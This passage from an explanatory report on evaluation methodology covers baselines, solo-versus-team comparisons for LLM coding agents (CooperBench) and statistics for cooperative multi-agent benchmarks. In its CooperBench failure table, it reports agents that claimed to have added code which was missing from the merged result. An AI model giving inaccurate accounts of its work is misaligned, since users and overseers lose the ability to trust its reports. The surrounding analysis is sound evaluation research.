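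An opponent trained to fight can also be too weak to serve as a good reference. If its designer stopped training it early or chose poor settings, beating it proves little. The designer should therefore report how they trained the opponent and how often it beats the original scripted army.

### Tasks without an opponent

Another response is to use tasks without opponents. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that the field relies too heavily on SMAC and Google Research Football, a simulated football game in which researchers commonly train a team against bots with fixed policies. In both games, part of the score depends on dealing with opponents, by surviving attacks in SMAC or by tackling and preventing goals in football. Papadopoulos and colleagues think this leaves out much of what robots in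 a warehouse or a rescue team would need, such as searching a large area together, sharing out tasks and acting at exactly the same moment. Ellis and colleagues separately object that agents in the football game see the complete state of play, which makes it easier for them to coordinate.

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared 11 algorithms on fully cooperative tasks. In the foraging task, agents must find food in a large grid and collect it together. In Pressure Plate, agents stand on plates to open doors for their teammates. In the warehouse task, robots find and deliver shelves. The table gives average returns for six of the algorithms. Higher is better, even where all the values are negative. MAA2C and MAPPO are standard methods. EMC, MASER and CDS, which already had leading reported results in SMAC or the football game, add rewards that encourage agents to explore.

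| Task | MAA2C | MAPPO | QMIX | EMC | MASER | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, seven agents | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 287 | 280 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 187 |
| Pressure Plate, four agents | −282 | −136 | −211 | −4,518 | −88 | −1,926 |
| Pressure Plate, six agents | −547 | −494 | −3,462 | −12,348 | −5,257 | −8,068 |
| Warehouse, four robots | 6.9 | 17.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.4 |

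The standard methods were more reliable overall. EMC and MASER did badly in most of the tasks, even though their extra rewards are supposed to help when ordinary rewards are rare. However, MASER did best in the smaller version of Pressure Plate, and CDS was among the best in the warehouse.

This is good evidence that success against SMAC's opponent does not automatically carry over to other kinds of teamwork. It is weaker evidence about the algorithms, because Papadopoulos and colleagues did not tune them extensively for the new tasks. They used default settings for the standard methods and QMIX, and the settings recommended in the original papers for the others. They report that preliminary tests showed no significant differences. But MAPPO's improvement on 3s_vs_4z shows how much an algorithm can gain from settings that suit the task, and EMC might have gained too.

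Equal training steps also did not mean equal computing time. In the warehouse, EMC took an average of 19 days to train and MAA2C took nine hours. In 19 days, a researcher could have trained MAA2C about 50 times with different settings. The comparison therefore favored EMC if the goal is to find which method works best in a fixed amount of computing time.

Even a test without a fixed opponent needs suitable reference agents. In Overcooked's Coordination Ring, none of the 11 algorithms learned anything useful in 100 million steps, and Papadopoulos and colleagues list it among the most challenging tasks. But in some kitchens, including this one, Carroll and colleagues' models trained to imitate humans from a handful of recorded games scored about as well as an average person. The kitchen is evidently hard to learn from rare rewards alone, even though cooking there is not especially difficult.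 If the 11 algorithms were the standard, an agent that delivered only a few soups would look impressive.

### From last to first in Melting Pot

In Melting Pot, ACB (formerly A3C) rose from last place to first, while V-MPO dropped from first to second and OPRE from second to last. ACB, the simplest of the three main agents, may be another reference agent that had looked weak because of how it was set up.

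Agapiou and colleagues mainly credit PopArt, which helps with rewards of very different sizes. V-MPO had PopArt in both versions, while ACB and OPRE had it only in the second. So part of V-MPO's original lead may have come from a general-purpose component that any of the agents could have used.

They did not test this explanation separately. They had also moved training to different hardware, readjusted the settings and added many new scenarios. OPRE also gained PopArt but still finished last, so PopArt alone cannot explain the whole ranking. To measure PopArt's effect, a researcher would train ACB with and without it and keep everything else the same.

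Agapiou and colleagues say they tuned the agents on only some of the worlds and did not tune any of them carefully. They describe the scores as a rough indication of what off-the-shelf methods can do, and encourage researchers to run their own baselines. An entrant that beats ACB's published score has therefore beaten a reasonable first attempt, which is a much lower standard than beating the best score anyone could get with ACB.

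### Choosing the strongest known baseline

Before calling a reference agent the "strongest known", a designer has to look for strong candidates and give each a fair chance. Experience with SMAC and Melting Pot suggests how to do this.

Every candidate reference agent should get the same tuning budget as the entrant. The designer should report how many settings were tried, the training steps for each and the total computing time, because the three can differ greatly. If the entrant uses a general-purpose component such as PopArt, the reference agents should have it too. When equal tuning is impractical, the designer can still publish the budgets and describe the result as a comparison with default settings. The designer should also check older publications for higher scores on the same task, which would have shown how VIP's 34% on 3s_vs_5z compared with earlier results.

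The candidates should include a simple hand-written agent. Testing one in 2019 would have shown that IQL and COMA were poor standards for some scenarios. An agent whose only input is the current time step is also useful, and both take little effort to build. If the time-only agent wins nearly as often as the best entrant, the task probably needs more variety before anyone uses it to measure coordination.

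The baseline also needs a version and a date. For a scripted opponent, the designer should record the map files, the exact version of the game and the difficulty level. The name of the level is not enough, because Samvelyan and colleagues call level 7 "very difficult", while *MAC-PO* (2023) calls it "Insane". For a reference agent that learns, the designer should publish the trained agent as well as its code and settings, since training it again may produce a different result.

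The designer should decide in advance when to replace the baseline. For example, they could replace a reference agent when another beats it by at least five percentage points across the same scenarios, in several training runs and with the same tuning budget. Once the reference agent wins 95% of its battles in a scenario, that scenario could move to an easy group and a harder one could replace it. The right numbers depend on how much the results vary, but fixing them early prevents the designer from changing the standard to suit a particular entrant.

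Replacing the baseline agent can change which entrants pass, so the designer should keep the old agent available, run the old and new agents on the same scenarios, and label each pass with the year of its baseline. Readers can then tell whether entrants have improved or the standard has changed.

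## Should a team of language-model agents be compared with one agent working alone?

A team of language-model agents also needs a strong reference agent, and an easy candidate is a single copy of the same model. The designer gives one agent the whole task, divides the same task among a team, and compares their success rates. The single agent's success rate is the solo baseline.

Comparing a team with one agent can help a company decide whether to pay for the team, by showing whether it does better for the same money or in the same time. It can also show a researcher how much success the agents lose because they have to coordinate. A team that loses a fifth of its potential to poor coordination may still be worth using if it finishes in half the time. But if one agent does just as well for less, the team is a waste of money even when it coordinates perfectly.

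### Matching the work and the budget

The fair solo baseline for a team is one agent doing the whole task. Suppose a task has two halves, and each of two agents completes its own half 70% of the time, independently. Both succeed 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, even if their work fits together perfectly. A designer who compared this with one agent's 70% on a single half would wrongly blame the 21-point difference on poor teamwork.

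The designer should measure that figure rather than calculate it from the 70%, because success on the two halves of a task is rarely independent. If each agent has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 50% chance on the others, the average is still 70%, but the pair now completes (0.81 + 0.25) / 2 = 53% of the tasks. A single agent may also do better on the second half of a task, having learned about the code during the first.

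To answer the company's question, the comparison must also give the single agent as much computing as the team. Two agents may use twice as much computing as one, and a single agent could use the extra computing for a second attempt. If each attempt succeeds 49% of the time, independently, and a reliable test shows which ones worked, two attempts succeed 1 − 0.51² = 74% of the time. A team that succeeds 60% of the time would therefore do better than a single agent with one attempt but worse than a single agent with two.

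### How CooperBench works

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to compare a team of agents with one agent working alone. It has 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source repositories. Each task asks for two new features in the same version of a program. The benchmark's 199 features are divided into groups, and each pair within a group makes one task, so a group of six features gives 15 tasks. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines.

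The two features are meant to be compatible, and the researchers wrote a joint solution for each group that passes all its tests. But in 77% of the tasks, the solutions they wrote separately for each feature conflict. In one task, for example, two agents change the same step of a program that stores images, one to make the images editable and the other to add backups.

A pair of agents goes through these steps:

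1. Each agent receives its own copy of the repository and the description of one feature. It cannot see its partner's description or files.
2. The agents edit files, run commands and send each other messages in ordinary English. A message appears in the partner's next prompt. Each agent can take up to 100 actions.
3. The benchmark merges the two sets of changes with Git, the standard tool for combining versions of code. If that fails, it tries keeping both agents' lines, and then uses a small language model trained to fix trivial conflicts.
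4. It runs the tests for both features on the merged code. The pair succeeds only if both sets pass.

The agents may divide the work differently, since only the merged result counts. In the solo setting, one agent receives both descriptions and works in one copy, so it has nothing to merge.

### The first results

Khatua and colleagues tested five models from 2025. Both members of each pair used the same model, so these are self-play results. The percentages come from the published counts of successes in 652 tasks.

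| Model | Solo | Pair | Pair's successes as a share of solo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% | 73% |
| All five | 31.9% | 17.1% | 54% |

Every model did worse in pairs than alone. The average loss was 30% in the researchers' summary, 41% in their analysis adjusted for difficulty, and 46% by the raw counts. A shortage of actions is unlikely to explain the loss, because each pair could take up to 200 actions in total and the researchers saw no gain from raising the limit.

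The last column is a normalised score, where 1 equals the model's own solo result. A weak programmer can score well on it because it has few solo successes to lose. Qwen3-30B-Instruct has the highest value but solved only 41 tasks alone and 30 in pairs. MiniMax-M2 was a much better programmer but lost the most, which suggests that skill at coding does not guarantee skill at coordinating.

The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have effort to spare for coordination when the programming is easy. But part of the pattern comes from how they measured difficulty. They rated each task by how many of the five models solved it alone, so no solo agent succeeded on the hardest tasks and the pairs could not do worse.

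In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, as the design suggests, some of this fall is expected because more features had to work. A 68.6% success rate for two agents implies about 83% for each, assuming they succeed independently. At that rate, three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual rates were lower, so larger teams probably did have more trouble coordinating. A solo agent with three or four features to write would have been a better comparison.

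### Why did the pairs fail?

To find the causes, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and sorted them into three groups:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist | 42% | One agent announced where it would insert a set of filters, and its partner wrote code that took no account of them |
| An agent did not do what it had promised | 32% | An agent reported that it had added a check at lines 100–104, but the check was missing from the merged code |
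| The agents failed to exchange the information they needed | 26% | One agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

The shares in the table add up to 100%, with no category for ordinary programming mistakes. GPT-5 failed 52% of the tasks when working alone, so many of the GPT-5 pairs that failed might have done so even without a coordination problem. The table therefore describes how coordination broke down, but the gap between solo and pair results is better evidence of how often those breakdowns mattered.

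The researchers also used GPT-5 to label visible symptoms in all the failed runs, such as duplicated work, repetitive status reports and unanswered questions. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an account by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives an example in which talking did not help. One agent warned its partner that adding a certain block of code would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete block, and did so.

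Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps but hardly changed how often the pairs succeeded. The five models' pairs averaged a 17.1% success rate with messages and 17.6% without. The merging procedure may have hidden a benefit, though. With an ordinary Git merge alone, GPT-5's pairs succeeded 20.4% of the time with messages and 13.9% without. Keeping both agents' lines whenever they conflicted raised both figures to about 27%. For GPT-5, the benchmark's merging procedure fixed much the same conflicts that messages had prevented.

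Agreeing on where to edit sometimes helped. Merge conflicts occurred in 29% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 52% of other runs. But agents can edit separate lines and still write code that does not work together. In one failed run, the two agents agreed on line numbers but never discussed which parameter values to use.

### What does the solo gap measure?

Besides not needing to send messages, a solo agent reads both task descriptions, can see its own earlier changes, and never has to merge two copies of the code. The gap between solo and team performance in CooperBench combines the effects of all these advantages.

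*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares a single agent given two requirements with two agents that worked in parallel on one requirement each and did not coordinate. All the agents could use the tests that would decide their score. On the pairs of requirements that the researchers call contradictory, the single agent succeeded 98% of the time and the parallel agents 38%. The requirements could evidently be satisfied together, so the difficulty came from dividing them between agents that each knew only one.

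Having the agents work in sequence removed much of the loss. When one agent finished and handed its code to the second, Claude Opus 4.8's success on contradictory requirements rose from 16% to 54%, at a similar cost. Giving both agents another turn cost significantly more and brought no discernible improvement. Benchmark designers who include a sequential pair as well as a solo agent could therefore measure how much of the gap between the team and the solo agent comes from working at the same time.

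Khatua and colleagues added two comparisons to a later version of the CooperBench study, for a conference in October 2026. The first covered only tasks where each agent could write its assigned feature alone. Pairs of agents using the best models still failed about half the time. An agent that succeeds once may fail on another attempt, but this would explain the whole failure rate only if each agent repeated its success just 71% of the time (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50). Running each agent several times on its own feature would measure its reliability.

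Pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while the agents solved about three in ten. Because nobody can score more than 100% alone, working in pairs lowered the people's success rate by at most 10 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-5. If the people's tasks were typical of the benchmark, splitting the work does not by itself make a loss as large as the agents' unavoidable.

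### Do newer models still lose?

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports CooperBench results for two newer models. On 47 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 26 times alone and 13 times in an ordinary pair. On this small sample, it was no better than the 2025 models at keeping its solo performance when paired.

Working in pairs seems to have reduced GPT-5.5's success rate less than GPT-5's. Ordinary GPT-5.5 pairs succeeded on 277 of 469 tasks (59%), while a team with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared notepad succeeded on 349 (74%). Du and colleagues place the solo agent between the two. If that order holds on these 469 tasks, the ordinary pairs had at most (349 − 277) / 349 = 21% fewer successes than the solo agent, compared with 42% fewer for GPT-5.

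Some of the improvement may have come from Git access rather than the newer model. The GPT-5.5 pairs could share code through Git, an optional setting that, according to CooperBench's documentation, lets agents fetch their partner's changes and merge them before the test. In the original experiments, agents could only exchange messages. Running GPT-5 with the same Git access would show how much of the improvement came from Git.

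Relic lets agents propose working rules after something goes wrong, such as requiring a review whenever shared code changes. Other agents approve the rules, and software enforces them. With Relic, pairs using Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 28 of the 47 tasks, compared with 13 for the ordinary pair and 26 for the solo agent. The two-task difference between the Relic pairs and the solo agent is too small to establish that the team was better.

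Du and colleagues also audited the benchmark and excluded 183 of its 652 tasks. In most of these, the tests required something that the descriptions contradicted, omitted or left unclear. For example, one description named an option "compress", but the tests used "compression". This mismatch affected nine tasks because the benchmark paired that feature with nine others.

Faulty tests tend to make solo agents and pairs fail together, which narrows the gap between them in percentage points. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 183 excluded tasks in both settings, its success rates on the other 469 would be about 65% alone and 36% in pairs. The gap would be nearly 30 points instead of 21, but the pair would still succeed 55% as often as the solo agent. Du and colleagues removed the same tasks for every system they compared, but they did the audit alongside Relic's runs, so Relic's failures may have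 influenced which faults they noticed. An independent audit would be useful.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

CooperBench is mainly about coordination. To find out whether a team is worth using, researchers also have to look at the resources it needs, which they usually measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

In their main experiment, Du and colleagues ran single agents and eight-member teams on ten software projects with three models, and counted the groups of related tests that each finished program passed in full. All the systems had the same number of scheduling steps, but they used very different numbers of tokens.

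| System | Groups passed in full | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Basic team | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
| Team with structured choice of actions | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
| Relic team | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

The basic team passed nearly twice as many groups as the single agent but used 13 times as many tokens, a difference of 42 million. The single agent might have passed more groups with those extra tokens. The structured team is better evidence for teamwork, because it did much better than the single agent on average while using only about a quarter more tokens. But the uncertainty ranges for those two results overlap, and the experiment did not give the single agent a matching budget.

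*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, single agents consistently matched or beat several kinds of team. The experiments used models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and Gemini 2.5 families.

The researchers explain this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Suppose one agent reads some documents and sends a summary to another, which has to answer a question using only the summary. Then

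I(correct answer; summary) ≤ I(correct answer; documents)

Here I measures how much information one variable gives about another. The summary cannot recover a fact missing from the documents, but it can lose one that the answer depends on. A single agent that reads the documents avoids this risk. However, the inequality covers only the information available, not how well an agent uses it. A team could still do better if the single agent had trouble finding the relevant facts in long documents and the summary made them easier to find.

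Researchers also have to decide what "equal" means. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) counts all the tokens the agents write, including hidden reasoning, commands to tools and messages to each other, and caps the total in every episode. Messages between agents therefore use up part of the team's budget, as they would in practice. But the count leaves out what the agents read, and a team can cost more to run than a single agent if every member has to read the same files.

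The researchers contrast their rule with an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of iterations and the same average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average, or roughly 670 reasoning tokens per turn, while a team with a central coordinator took 27.7 turns, or roughly 170 tokens per turn. Equal totals can therefore leave each team member with far fewer tokens for reasoning. This is a real drawback of dividing the work, but it could also make the team look worse than it would with a larger budget.

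The single agents and the teams also have to be given the same tasks. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), a study of agents that help manage industrial equipment, single-agent runs used an average of 121,000 tokens and team runs about 63,000. This difference may come from the tasks rather than from teamwork. Only the single agents handled decisions about work orders, which took 244,000 tokens each on average. Their other three types of task took between 35,000 and 85,000.

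### Does the way of dividing the work matter?

A team's result also depends on who gets which part. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) compares a single agent with three kinds of team on software projects. One team divided the work by file. Another, made with Claude Code's team feature, organised itself. The third used Co-Coder, the researchers' own method, which keeps closely connected parts of a program together when it divides the work. These are the average results on a set of projects called DevEval:

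| System | Tests passed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8% | 800 seconds |
| Team divided by file | 57.7% | 806 seconds |
| Self-organised Claude Code team | 54.1% | 536 seconds |
| Co-Coder team | 68.1% | 442 seconds |

The Co-Coder team passed more tests than the single agent in just over half the time, and cost $0.18 rather than $0.25. The team was better on all three measures, so giving both the same budget would not reverse the result. On a harder set of projects, the Co-Coder team passed 34.1% of the tests, compared with 20.1% for the single agent and 23.3% for the team that divided the work by file. On simple projects where one agent succeeded alone, all the systems did about equally well.

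Dividing the work by file barely helped because the agents wrote parts that did not fit together and had to redo them. The self-organised team was faster than the single agent but slightly less successful, so whether to use it depends on how much the user values speed.

CooperBench does the opposite of Co-Coder and deliberately gives overlapping changes to different agents, because a task with no overlap would hardly test coordination. Its solo gap is therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary software team would perform if somebody divided the work sensibly. The gap is more relevant when nobody controls how the work is divided, as when two companies' agents happen to change the same program.

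### Where a solo baseline does not help

A solo baseline needs a task that one agent can do. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, where each cook depends on the other, a single cook would score zero, so a pair would beat it by serving one soup. The designer could instead let one program control both cooks, but that program would plan for both and have no partner to coordinate with. Its score would estimate what the kitchen can produce, though a pair could still score low because of poor cooking rather than poor coordination.

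The same difficulty arises when agents cannot pool their information. Suppose two hospitals' agents have to arrange a patient's transfer without showing each other all their records. One agent with both sets of records might make a better plan, but the hospitals could not use such an agent. The difference between its score and the pair's would reflect the limit on sharing records as well as any failure to cooperate.

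A single agent's score also doesn't measure how an agent would handle a partner with different interests. In the concert example from the first section, one agent choosing for both friends would always send them to the same concert, for a combined payoff of 3. It would never face a partner who insisted on Stravinsky or have to decide when to give way. For mixed-motive tasks, such as those for Concordia's language-model agents, the designer has to include partners that have their own goals.

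## How sure can one be that a baseline has been beaten?

Comparing an agent with a baseline means comparing two average scores, and both would change if the designer ran the test again. Suppose an entrant averages 0.72 with 12 held-out partners and the reference agent averages 0.68 with the same 12. The entrant may be the better teammate, or the 0.04 difference may be due to chance.

Some of the luck in an average score comes from the individual episodes. The same two cooks in the same kitchen can deliver more soup in one episode than in the next, because the game and the agents' choices are partly random. Running more episodes reduces the effect of this randomness on the average.

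Training adds further uncertainty. Reinforcement learning starts from random network weights, set by a number called the seed, and the same method can produce a good agent from one seed and a poor one from another. This variation matters if the claim is about a training method, but not if it is about one finished agent, whose seed is already fixed.

The rest of the uncertainty comes from which partners, or in Melting Pot which scenarios, were drawn. Only this part concerns how the entrant would do with partners it has not yet met, and those are usually the ones a user cares about. Even a million episodes with the same 12 partners would not be evidence of how it would do with a thirteenth.

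### The standard error with K partners

Suppose one finished agent plays N episodes with each of K partners, drawn at random from all the partners it might meet. The standard error of its average score is

standard error = √( sp² / K + se² / (K × N) )

Here sp is the spread (standard deviation) of the agent's true average from partner to partner, and se is the spread between episodes with the same partner. The standard error is roughly how far the measured average tends to be from the average over all possible partners. With invented values of sp = 0.2 and se = 0.3, it comes to:

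| Partners | Episodes with each | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 0.064 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 0.058 |
| 48 | 10 | 480 | 0.032 |

Multiplying the episodes by 100 barely reduces the error, because N appears only in the second term. With 12 partners, the error cannot fall below 0.2 / √12 = 0.058. Using four times as many partners halves the error and takes only a twenty-fifth as many episodes as the middle row.

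A designer who treats the 120 episodes in the first row as 120 independent results would get a standard error of √((0.2² + 0.3²) / 120) = 0.033, about half the true figure. With 1,000 episodes per partner, the same mistake gives 0.003, nearly 18 times too small. Tests of language models have a similar problem when a model answers each question several times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing such tests, cites work by Miller in which the correct standard errors could be more than three times the usual ones. When every partner plays the same number of episodes, the designer can avoid the mistake by averaging the episodes for each partner, then dividing the standard deviation of the K averages by √K.

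For a fixed total number of episodes, it is always at least as good to spread them over more partners. Designers repeat episodes because a new partner costs more than another episode with an old one. The most efficient number of episodes per partner is

N = (se / sp) × √(cost of a partner / cost of an episode)

If making a partner costs as much as 100 episodes, the invented values give 1.5 × 10 = 15 episodes each.

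Repeating episodes with the same partner helps more when results vary a lot between episodes but little between partners. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of language models on the same questions, which are analogous to partners here. The randomness in a model's answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, having both models answer the same questions and averaging their repeated answers reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. A designer could find out which source of variation is larger by measuring both in a short pilot.

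Some benchmarks do not sample partners. *IMP-MARL* (2023), in which agents jointly plan the maintenance of structures, uses 10,000 test episodes, which is reasonable for a team that trained together and will work together. The Melting Pot contest raised the number of episodes per scenario from 4 in development to 80 in the final, which reduced the effect of chance within each scenario but not in the selection of scenarios.

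The formula also assumes that the K partners are independent random draws, which they rarely are. If the 12 partners come from three training methods, and partners from the same method behave identically, K is effectively 3. The standard error is then √(0.2² / 3 + 0.3² / 120) = 0.12, almost twice the figure in the table. Partners that a designer selected for diversity, as in ZSC-Eval, are not a random draw either. They probably differ more than the partners an agent would meet in use, so the formula gives only a rough guide.

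### Giving both agents the same partners

A difficult partner lowers both the entrant's score and the reference agent's. If both agents play with the same partners, the designer can subtract the reference agent's score from the entrant's for each partner and work with the differences. For example, if the entrant scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 with four partners and the reference agent scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the scores vary widely, but the entrant leads by 0.1 with every partner.

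In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) worked this out for maps instead of partners. Reveron-Fonseca trained agents with and without a memory to find a red ball in small grid worlds, using 30 seeds for each kind. On the same 64 test maps, the agents with a memory succeeded 84.0% of the time and the others 58.9%. Re-running the trained agents made it possible to separate the effects of the seed, the map and the episode.

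Some maps were harder for all agents, but these differences in difficulty cancel out when both kinds of agent play the same maps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between them on those 64 maps, one needs 3 seeds if the gap is 20 points, 11 if it is 10 points, and 43 if it is 5 points.

The difficulty of the maps matters again when the claim is about new maps. Measuring the gap to within 5 points then takes 178 seeds instead of 21. For the agents without a memory, the choice of 64 maps alone leaves an uncertainty of about 7 points either way, however many seeds the experimenter trains. Reducing that uncertainty to 5 points would take at least 140 maps. Reveron-Fonseca therefore recommends more maps rather than more seeds for such claims. The same reasoning applies to tests of cooperation, but the numbers do not, because the study covers only one task and a single agent at a time.

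Cooperation can be less favourable to this kind of comparison, because partners differ in convention as well as in difficulty. In the corridor, F beats A by 0.3 with every robot that keeps right and loses by 0.7 with every robot that keeps left. In an even pool, F is 0.2 worse on average, but the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, just as large as the spread of F's own scores. Subtracting A's scores has removed nothing. The usual approximation for an 80% chance of detecting a gap is

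partners needed = 7.85 × (spread of the differences)² / (true gap)²

which gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.04, or about 50 partners. A test with 12 would often fail to separate two agents that behave quite differently.

Yang and colleagues tested with as many partners and episodes as in the first row of the table above. They give each score with a standard error, so a reader can check how secure their method's four first places in Burrito are. The last two columns here are calculated from those figures, treating the errors as independent:

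| Kitchen | Their method | Best other method | Lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 249.0 ± 12.2 | 165.5 ± 10.6 | 83.5 | 16.2 |
| Hallway | 78.1 ± 5.3 | 61.5 ± 5.1 | 16.6 | 7.4 |
| FC | 25.4 ± 8.9 | 24.0 ± 4.3 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Ring | 125.8 ± 5.6 | 77.3 ± 5.9 | 48.5 | 8.1 |

The leads in Open and Ring are more than five times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to luck. The lead in Hallway is a little over twice its standard error, and in FC the two methods are practically equal. How far these results extend to new partners depends on whether the standard errors measure variation between partners or only between episodes or training runs, and a results table should make that clear.

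### How many training runs?

To support a claim about a training method, the designer also has to run the training several times, because results from very few runs can be less certain than they look. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety limits, researchers trained every baseline from 20 seeds and measured how the 95% confidence interval changed as they added runs. The interval extended about 90% of the average score either way with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with all 20, and a designer who stopped at three would have been overconfident.

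Testing on more episodes is a poor substitute for doing more training runs. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) found only minor gains from testing on more than ten episodes when there were ten training runs.

### Picking the best by luck

Designers often test several baseline agents and use the highest score as the threshold. That score is probably too high. Suppose five baselines are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 0.064. One of them will have had better luck than the rest, and it sets the threshold. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The expected excess grows with the number of candidates:

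| Equally good candidates | Expected excess, in standard errors | With a standard error of 0.064 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.098 |

An entrant that is truly 0.05 better than all five baselines would therefore fall short of the threshold on average. Luck raises the threshold less if all the baselines play with the same partners and do badly with the same ones, and hardly at all if one baseline is far better than the others. The effect can add up when the designer picks the best baseline separately in each scenario, as the Melting Pot contest did, because luck then raises the threshold in every scenario.

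The same thing happens on the entrant's side when it gets several tries. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* says that each team chose up to three submissions for the final evaluation and was ranked by the best of them. One team submitted two versions of its program for Allelopathic Harvest, one preferring red berries and the other green, so it could benefit whichever colour suited the hidden scenarios better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a similar advantage on a public ranking of chatbots, where a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish the best.

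Luck can raise the threshold an entrant must beat as well as the entrant's own score, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

The effect can be as large as the progress that a leaderboard reports. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for 14 language-model benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries had attempted the same 500 programming tasks. They drew 268 of those tasks at random, with repeats allowed, ranked all the models again and recorded how much better the new winner did on that sample than on the full set. To estimate the inflation, they averaged this difference over 5,000 samples and scaled it down to allow for the smaller number of tasks.

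The two leaders had tied at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points, which gives a corrected score of 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. None of these benchmarks tests cooperation, and a cooperation test with 12 partners averages over far fewer draws than a test with 500 tasks.

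The simplest protection is to choose an agent using one set of partners and score it with another. A designer can use half the partners to find the best baseline, then set the threshold from that baseline's score with the other half. A contest can split partners the same way to choose and score submissions, or require each team to name a single submission before the final.

Luck can also affect a comparison when researchers choose which point in training to report. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined CURL, an algorithm for learning Atari games from little play. CURL's published results were based on maximum scores, while those of DER, an earlier algorithm, were not. When they scored DER the same way as CURL, DER did far better.

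### The interquartile mean and the probability of improvement

Agarwal and colleagues also proposed better ways to summarise a few training runs on many tasks. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew small groups of runs to see what a researcher with a normal budget would have reported. The median score across games, the usual summary, needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable, but most publications relied on three to ten.

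Their replacement was the interquartile mean. The researcher pools the scores from all runs and tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The invented contest team that scored 3.7 in one world and 0.2 in the other three has an ordinary average of 1.075 but an interquartile mean of 0.2. In the actual Melting Pot contest, taking an interquartile mean over episodes left the ranking of the teams unchanged but brought their scores much closer together.

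The interquartile mean has a serious drawback for testing cooperation: it discards the lowest quarter of scores, which may come from the very partners an agent cannot work with. Suppose nine of 12 robots in the corridor keep right and three keep left. F's mean score is 0.75, but its interquartile mean is 1, because that calculation leaves out the three collisions and three of the successes. A scores 0.7 on both measures. Anyone who uses the interquartile mean across partners should also report the score with the worst partner.

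The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of method X beats a run of method Y on a randomly chosen task. If three runs of X score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a task and three runs of Y score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, X wins six of the nine possible pairings, or 67%. Researchers average this figure over all the tasks. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with varied levels, Agarwal and colleagues found that a number of published improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the method they were compared with. One method that its developers had presented as better than another had a 40% to 50% chance of beating it.

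This measure ignores the size of each win. If we compute it over partners instead of tasks, and 60% of the robots in the pool keep right, F has a 0.6 probability of beating A, but its average is lower (0.6 versus 0.7).

Both measures need confidence intervals, which Agarwal and colleagues compute by bootstrapping. A program randomly redraws the training runs within each task, allowing repeats, then recalculates the summary, and does this many times. The tasks stay fixed, so if a designer replaces tasks with partners, the interval will cover new training runs with the same partners, but not new partners. To cover new partners, the program has to redraw the partners too.

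### The 2022 protocol for cooperative reinforcement learning

A year later, Gorsane and colleagues brought these methods to cooperative reinforcement learning in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. They surveyed 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022 and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty and many omitted the number of test episodes. Published results for QMIX on the StarCraft scenario MMM2 disagreed even when the game version, training length and every other reported detail matched.

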